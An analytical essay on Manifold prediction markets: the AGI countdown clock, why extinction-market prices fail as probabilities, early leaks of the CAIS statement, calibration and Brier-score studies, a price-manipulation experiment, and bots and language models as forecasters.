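Manifold's page on AI displays a large clock counting down to AGI. The date comes from the market *AGI When?*, which belongs to Manifold's own AI account and has about 1,100 traders. The market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". In this test, judges chat by text with the AI and with people who try to help the judges tell them from the AI. The AI passes if the judges cannot reliably tell the difference. The criteria are still marked as a draft.

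In one Turing test that traders discussed, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted five minutes. Traders expected the market to require hours of questioning by experts.

The market's criteria refer to a Metaculus question and to a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. A user named dreev opened a separate Manifold market on the bet. One trader there thought Kurzweil should lose under the bet's exact terms, because no company will train an AI to lie well enough to pass for a human. Another thought one of the men might concede, which could let the market resolve without a test.

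The clock's expected year for AGI has been getting later. It showed 2031 by April 2025 and 2034 by May. By early March 2026 it had shown 2036 and 2038, and by May 9 it showed 2046. These figures are averages, which distant years pull upward. When the clock showed 2031, a trader added up the probabilities for individual years and found a 62% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, which made the median at least two years earlier than the average.

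However, the difference between an average and a median cannot explain 2046. Traders treat the last answer, 2049, as "2049 or later". With an average only three years below that, the implied chance of AGI by the end of 2029 can be at most 15%, since 2029 is 20 years before 2049. AI improved quickly over the same period, so news about AI is unlikely to explain a fall from 62% to 15% or less. It seems more likely that traders came to doubt anyone would ever hold the test, or that a few of them bought the later years and nobody bothered to correct the price. Either way, the clock is a poor guide to when capable AI will arrive.

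Forecasts that define AGI differently give different dates. *Forecasting AGI*, which predates these moves, found even odds of AGI before 2028 on Manifold and before mid-2030 on Metaculus, under different criteria. Comparing two such dates mixes disagreement about AI with disagreement about what counts as AGI.

Whether a market can be settled also depends on who will be around to judge it. A user called RemNi opened a series of markets with the same description of AGI, one for each year up to 2048, then deleted the account. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had 341 traders and a price of 1.1% by November 1, 2025, so its outcome was hardly in doubt, but the later years were a problem. A moderator, dreev, suggested making the series follow the Turing test market. Several traders objected that they had bet NO because they did not think passing a Turing test would be enough for AGI.

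Another proposal was the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire for remote work as it would a person. One trader objected that RemNi's description requires an AI to learn quickly and from experience, but a coding agent might replace a programmer without doing either. Canceling the markets would have taken back profits people had already made. dreev also disclosed a large bet on NO, which a stricter definition would help. Traders in such a series have to predict both AI progress and a future argument among moderators.

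### Why extinction prices are not probabilities

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several markets on human extinction, including Lars Doucet's *Will AI wipe out all biological life on Earth before 2100?* Another, by Jonathan Ray, is on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the applicable markets correctly. Ray's market is a joke, but it points to the reason these prices fail, which is that nobody would be left to resolve the markets if humanity were wiped out.

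Suppose a YES share on human extinction within four years costs Ṁ0.10, and a trader believes the true chance is 90%. On an ordinary question the trader should buy YES, but this share pays only if the trader is dead. In every future where the trader can spend mana, a YES share held to the end is worth nothing and a NO share is worth Ṁ1. A trader who expects extinction therefore has the same reason to buy NO as one who thinks it absurd, and even traders who know the danger have no financial reason to push the price up to the true probability.

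If everyone followed this logic and waiting cost nothing, the price would be close to zero. But waiting does have a cost. A NO share bought at Ṁ0.90 and paid four years later returns (1/0.90)^(1/4) − 1, or 2.7% a year, and traders can usually do better elsewhere on the site. In general, someone who wants a yearly return of r and must wait T years will pay no more than 1/(1 + r)^T for NO, even if they are certain humanity will survive. Any YES price below the figures in this table is too low to attract that person's mana:

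| Years until payout | Trader wants 5% a year | Trader wants 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 17.7% | 51.8% |
| 14 | 49.5% | 92.2% |
| 74 | 97.3% | over 99.9% |

A price of 10% on extinction by 2030 is therefore compatible with almost any belief about the danger. *scrooge mcduck's shortform* makes the same two complaints and concludes that such markets trade like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's list calls them "mana-weighted polls". That is a fair description, and a poll of people who follow AI closely has some value, but its prices can be inconsistent. Under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct*, a commenter noted that extinction from any cause was priced lower than extinction caused by AI.

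In a market on whether AI will cause human extinction, loans make it cheaper to hold NO during the long wait for the market to resolve. They don't give traders a reason to buy YES, because dead traders can't spend their winnings. If loans worked perfectly, they would push the price of YES toward zero, however great the danger was.

Selling early is more promising. Someone who buys YES at 5% can sell at 15% if people become more frightened, and collect the profit while still alive. The price then becomes a forecast of other traders' future opinions. Each buyer needs to find a later buyer, and the last one can't. Such a market might show early on that alarm is growing, but it would not show whether the alarm was justified.

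Markets on smaller disasters avoid the problem because survivors can collect their winnings. Traders in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* have given a 3% chance for 2030 and a 22% chance that it does not happen by 2100, but there are only eight of them. Kendiukhov has opened markets on a military operation to slow down AI development, and on whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. scrooge mcduck proposes extrapolating from smaller disasters to larger ones, since plagues, wars and financial crises tend to follow a power law, in which the worst events are rare but far worse than typical ones.

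That works only if AI disasters follow a similar curve, and Yudkowsky expects they won't. Commenting on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which had seven traders and a price of 5%, he wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. A YES holder can profit only in the narrower case where half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out. If he is right, a low price on medium-sized disasters is not reassuring, because extinction would come without a medium-sized disaster first.

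Conditional markets do not help if they still pay out on extinction. One market in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which had two traders, gave a 66% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 if there was a catastrophe and the response was insufficient. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* has a more inventive design. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 about what risk estimate would have been correct in 2023. The market pays out only if humanity survives, so traders can collect. But survivors may underrate a danger they escaped. The wait is also 74 years, and one trader asked what would happen if the creator died before then.

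Yudkowsky's market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, is best read as a survey. Traders bet on competing explanations, such as alignment turning out to be easier than expected. To settle it, someone would have to judge how good the future was compared with how good it could have been, then pick one cause among several that probably overlapped. The prices show which explanations Manifold's users find most plausible, and newcomers to the debate may find the list useful.

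### News that reached traders early

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, with very little explanation. Manifold's users could bet on the crisis as it unfolded. It was easy to settle whether Altman would return, since he was back within days, but markets on why the board had fired him were much harder to resolve because the people involved gave different accounts.

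Six months earlier, traders had learned news before it was public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures from AI executives and researchers for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On May 20, 2023, ten days before publication, a user named Quinesweeper opened the market *Will there be another well-recognized letter/statement on AI risk by May 31, 2023?*, along with versions for June and July. Traders with no inside knowledge quickly bet the May market down from 50% to 10%.

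Then people who knew about the statement began buying YES. The Center asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Quinesweeper sold the YES shares and asked Manifold to remove the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Quinesweeper hid some comments instead, which made people more curious. Another user had seen the statement's text, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two friends, who also bet heavily.

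Some of these insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying shares at a low price, and they filled the comments with jokes to make the whole thing look like a prank. These tactics worked fairly well. Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, was 95% sure that someone had inside information, but less sure about the date. The day before publication, Jack still put the chance for May at only 55%, and lost mana betting on NO. Inside information makes a price more accurate only as quickly as insiders choose to reveal it, and these insiders profited by revealing it slowly.

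Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement, had heard that it would appear at 2 a.m. in California. Grace stayed up refreshing the page and bet only once the statement was public. The bet moved the price from 59% to 92%, about 24 minutes before the Center announced the statement on Twitter.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that an early leak could have reached journalists before the press material was ready and weakened the statement's effect. A lawyer who commented later thought that learning the news a few days early was worth very little, while leaks make people share less next time. Another commenter thought people should not have traded on the information, but Manifold was right to leave the market up. The public gained only a few days' notice of a press release, and the Center risked losing control of its launch. Manifold apologized to the Center but did not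 promise to delete such markets in future.

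## How accurate are Manifold's prices, and how easily are they moved?

Nobody will ever collect winnings from an extinction market, but anyone can compare prices with outcomes in Manifold's settled markets. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counts about 98,000 yes/no markets that traders and creators had settled by October 2026.

The simplest test of accuracy is calibration. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other prices. Good calibration isn't enough, though. If 40% of all questions resolve YES, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell which events are more likely than others.

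The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance, a team's victory 60% and a bill's passage 20%. It rains, the team loses and the bill fails. The gaps are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the average is 0.137. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

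Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions are easier than others. On fair coin flips, a perfect forecaster scores 0.25. On events that each have a 5% chance, a forecaster who always says 5% averages 0.0475 without being more skillful. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* makes this mistake by comparing Metaculus's 0.111 with Manifold's 0.168, since the two sites had different questions.

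The score also depends on when prices are measured. Manifold's *Calibration* page showed a score of 0.173 in March 2026, using prices at the moment of randomly sampled trades. Chen and colleagues found 0.049 for markets on outside events, but they used the last price before trading stopped, when the answer is often nearly known.

### What Manifold claims

Manifold says that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so this has to be a claim about calibration. It means that among markets with similar prices, the share that resolves YES is usually within four points of the price.

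Manifold draws its calibration chart by sampling 2% of past trades every hour from resolved yes/no markets with at least 15 traders, so a busy market counts many times. Manifold notes that this may understate its accuracy, because the sample includes large mistaken trades that others immediately correct. But the 15-trader cutoff would exclude more than half of the markets on outside events in the sample that Chen and colleagues drew, since the median one had 12 traders besides its creator. Manifold says its calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, which is a reason to worry about markets with fewer traders.

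Manifold's other main claim, that it beat the real-money prediction markets in the 2022 US midterm elections, is true. In *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, firstsigma found that Manifold scored better than Polymarket and PredictIt, but worse than Metaculus and the polling site FiveThirtyEight. But firstsigma, who was one of Manifold's largest traders, thinks much of the lead was noise. Manifold did well because its prices were close to FiveThirtyEight's, and they were close partly because firstsigma had bet heavily that FiveThirtyEight was right.

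A second copy of Manifold, which ran a tournament with its own play money, had nearly the same trading system but different users. It gave Republicans a 74% chance of winning the Senate, against 58% on the main site. Democrats kept the Senate, and the tournament site finished last among the platforms compared. Races in the same election tend to go the same way, so a midterm is closer to one test than to dozens. firstsigma estimated that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to show that one platform was better than another.

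### Comparisons on the same questions

The fairest comparisons use questions that appear on both sites. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compares 64 of them. Metaculus had the better Brier score, 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107, and was ahead on 48 questions. The author worked for Metaculus and did not choose the questions at random. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on these questions, so its lead may be due as much to the size of its crowd as to its method.

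For a larger project, *Calibration City*, the Manifold user wasabipesto matched 931 markets across Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. Charitable donors funded the work through Manifund. No platform was best on every topic. Kalshi led by a few percent overall, Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports, and Metaculus was best on science. Austin Chen, who had left Manifold by then, gave the project $5,100 and was "slightly peeved" at how low Manifold ranked. Another donor, Ryan Kidd, was concerned that closed markets provide little evidence about long-range AI questions, most of which are still open.

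Polymarket probably also beat Manifold on the 2024 US election. One Manifold user had opened a market on which site would do better and promised to score both on many races at several dates. Soon after the vote, the user wrote that Polymarket looked likely to win because it had given Donald Trump higher odds in nearly every swing state. A trader added that Manifold had reacted far too slowly on election night. The user had still not finished scoring in December.

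Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* argues that Trump's victory should change opinions of Manifold and Metaculus very little. Those two sites had put his chances near 50%, and the real-money markets had put them near 60%. Scott Alexander had been 90% sure that Manifold and Metaculus were right. Trump's victory was only slightly more likely if the real-money markets were right, so Alexander's confidence falls to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 88%. The results in individual states add some evidence, but polling errors in one state tend to appear in the others.

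### Betting on other people's goals

Manifold's users often open markets about themselves, for example on whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday or stay off social media for a month. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 of these markets, opened by 1,660 people, and rebuilt each one's price history from its orders. They compared them with two sets of markets on outside events, 6,272 opened by people who had never opened a market about themselves and 4,486 opened by people who had.

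The average final price in the personal markets was 49.4%, 4.4 points higher than the 45.0% that resolved YES. For outside events the gap was 0.9 points. Prices near 0% and 100% were about right in both groups, so most of the error was in the middle. Among personal markets priced between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points, and a goal priced at 50% came true about 39% of the time. Some of the difference between the groups arises because personal markets are smaller and end at different prices. After adjusting for this, a difference of about 2 points remained, even between markets by the same person.

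Nearly all the markets opened at 50%, and the overpricing appeared only after people began to bet. On the first day, bettors other than the creator pushed prices on outside events down by 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen. They pushed prices on people's goals down by only 0.8 points, although those markets also resolved YES less than half the time. When the question was about a misfortune, such as a relapse or an illness, they pushed the price down by 6.4 points, and those markets were not overpriced.

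Bettors may want the person to succeed, or they may know nothing about the person except the stated goal and take it at face value. The study's data can't show which explanation is right. Bettors who had dealt with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did, which is weak evidence against the idea that friends push the price up to show support.

In personal markets, which are about the creator's own goal, trading moved the price an average of 27.8 points closer to the outcome. The creator's orders accounted for 10.6 of those points, or 38%, compared with 9% of the movement in markets on outside events. Nearly half of the creator's contribution to personal markets came in the last day, when a forecast is least useful.

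Since the bias is known, it may seem that readers could simply subtract it. A standard way of splitting up the Brier score shows why that barely helps:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well prices separate the markets that resolve YES from those that resolve NO. Uncertainty depends only on how often markets resolve YES.

| Markets | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
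|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal goals | 0.004 | 0.146 | 0.247 | 0.105 |
| Outside events | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.243 | 0.049 |

Removing all the miscalibration would change the personal markets' score only from 0.105 to 0.101. Nearly all of their disadvantage comes from poorer discrimination, which adjusting the prices can't fix because it adds no new information. When Chen and colleagues fitted a correction to markets from before 2025 and applied it to later ones, the score improved by 1.5%, which could be due to chance.

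A thin market can be wrong even if everyone in it is honest and wants to win, because the one person who knows the answer may not trade until the end. An outside analysis of thin markets, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, found that prices did no better than the base rate (the share of all markets that resolve YES) when markets had little trading and many months to run. As a rule of thumb, it recommends markets that run for at least 20 days and have at least Ṁ350 of total trading.

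### The manipulation experiment

Manifold argues on its calibration page that manipulation corrects itself because traders can profit by fixing a wrong price. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who found that a manipulator can make a market more accurate by giving informed traders someone to profit from.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how easily Manifold's prices can be moved between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought YES in the first group to raise each price by five percentage points, bought NO in the second to lower it by five, and placed no bets in the third. Because they chose the direction at random, their bets contained no information, and other traders in a well-functioning market should have reversed the price changes. They excluded markets with fewer than 10 traders and those where the bet would have cost more than Ṁ200,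 then worth $2.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the YES and NO groups | Share of the shift undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Spending $2 or less could shift a typical market's price for two months. Excluding the few markets that had resolved by day 60, traders had undone 41% of the shift by then.

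Prices recovered more in busier markets. After a week, traders had undone 51% of the shift in markets with bets in the day before the experiment, but only 19% in the others. They had undone 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, they had undone 47%, against 23% for other questions, probably because they could check the Metaculus forecast. Only the difference for recent betting is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the others are in the same direction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, people undid just 37% of the shift in a week.

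The market maker's arithmetic explains much of this. In a pool with 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs Ṁ105.5. A trader who is certain that 50% is right can push it back by spending Ṁ95.5 on 201 NO shares, which are worth Ṁ100.5 on average. The expected profit is Ṁ5, the same amount Manifold pays for making one prediction on the first day of a streak, and the trader may wait months for it.

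Traders also learn from the price. Someone who estimated 50% and sees 55% may conclude that another trader knows something. In simulations, Rasooly and Rozzi found that the more traders learn in this way, the longer a false price lasts. But a false price can last even without such learning. When 11 simulated traders each had Ṁ100, held widely different beliefs and didn't learn from the price, the market undid only about 40% of the shift before it settled. Traders who disagree have no common price to return to, and each can spend only a limited amount.

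A determined manipulator who bet repeatedly in one market could affect its price more than the experiment did. An attempt at a very large shift might fail, though, because it would look suspicious and give other traders more to gain by correcting it. Hanson's argument may well hold for large, busy markets, but most of Manifold's markets are small and have little trading.

### Does play money make forecasts worse?

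A 2004 study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that play-money and real-money sports markets were about equally accurate. Their explanation, quoted by Rasooly and Rozzi, was that the essential ingredient is a motivated and knowledgeable community of traders. However, a 2006 study by Rosenbloom and Notz, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that real money improved accuracy for events other than sports. Both play-money and real-money sports bettors can draw on plentiful statistics and professional odds, so real money may matter least in sports.

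Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* of July 2026 rated the company's own play-money market equal to Polymarket and Kalshi on calibration and Brier score. Hypermind has an interest in that result, but it still suggests that a well-run play-money market can be as accurate as real-money ones, whether or not Manifold is.

Rasooly and Rozzi used Manifold's experiment with cash prizes to test directly whether money makes prices harder to move. They repeated their study in 110 sweepcash markets, shifting prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Manifold announced the end of sweepcash on the day they were due to finish, so they have complete data for only six days. On each of those days, prices remained higher in the markets where they had bet on YES. Among markets with bets in the previous day, traders undid 43% of the shift with sweepcash and 51% with mana. The sample is too small to show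 that traders corrected prices better with either currency, but they did not fully correct them with cash.

One advantage of play money, as firstsigma points out, is that a trader's mana balance depends more on their past predictions, whereas their balance on a real-money site depends mostly on their job. Past predictions matter less to the balance of anyone who buys a lot of mana.

### Whales, self-judging and betting for fun

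Whales, traders with enough mana to set a price alone, have long drawn complaints. Isaac King, a Manifold user, turned the complaint into a game with a market called *Whales vs Minnows*. The outcome depended on how the number of YES shares held compared with the number of people holding NO. A few rich traders therefore competed with a crowd, and the price could measure only the two sides' mana and recruiting.

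When a whale (a trader who bets very large amounts) is wrong on a question about the outside world, other traders can profit by betting against them. A whale can also be right, as firstsigma was about the Senate in 2022. But a reader who sees a price of 58% cannot tell whether it reflects the judgment of 200 people or one.

Another complaint is that creators resolve their own markets, a conflict of interest that looks worst when the question is about the creator. Chen and colleagues found that people betting on their own goals picked the winning side 4 percentage points more often than strangers in the same market, mostly near the end of the market. They may have known how they were doing, worked harder because of the bet, or resolved the market in their own favor. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the prices people had paid. Creators as a group were therefore not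 making easy profits from strangers, though individuals may still have cheated, a problem Manifold leaves to its moderators.

*Manifold Markets isn't very good* makes the broadest complaint, that Manifold is really a form of social media where users bet for fun. The post says prices are systematically too high because traders expect things to happen that don't. It also says Manifold did worse in an Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest than a plain average of predictions from the same number of people.

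People do bet on Manifold for fun, but that doesn't make its prices useless, because careless bettors give careful ones a reason to stay. The bias toward YES is also small where it matters most, at 0.9 points for outside events in the 2026 study. It is much larger in the personal markets, which are the most like social media. The contest result is a stronger objection, because if a simple average does better than the market, the trading has added nothing for that set of questions.

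### Bots and language models

Bots made about a fifth of the purchases that Chen and colleagues examined, excluding those by each market's creator. The bots' purchases were on the winning side about 17 percentage points less often than other traders' purchases in the same market. That doesn't prove the bots lost mana, since a bot that buys long shots will usually lose and occasionally win a lot. But in personal markets, their orders moved prices an average of 1.5 points away from the outcome. The figures cover trading since 2021, so they mostly describe simple bots and are a poor guide to what the language models of late 2026 can do.

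Researchers also use Manifold's questions to test how well language models forecast. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) is an early example. Manifold has many questions with known answers, and researchers can compare a model's forecasts with the prices set by human traders. The answers may be in the model's training data, so the questions have to be newer than the model.

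About one in seven of the resolved yes/no markets in the 2026 study has wording such as "I", "my" or "we", and a model can't research personal matters such as whether a stranger went to the gym. Two research assistants who read a sample of questions agreed only 55% of the time on whether an outsider could verify the answer. The final price often reflects news that the model has not seen, which makes the human traders look better than they were. A researcher who ignores canceled orders also gets the final price wrong in 8% of markets, because many of those orders were partly filled before they were canceled.

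An AI model that forecasts better than the crowd could compete with Manifold, since readers could ask it for a forecast instead of looking at a price. It could also bet through Manifold's programming interface, including in markets that people leave uncorrected because the expected profit, perhaps Ṁ5, is too small to interest them. It would help less with markets on personal goals. For those, Chen and colleagues suggest asking the person with the goal to report progress or state a probability, which may help more than attracting extra bettors.
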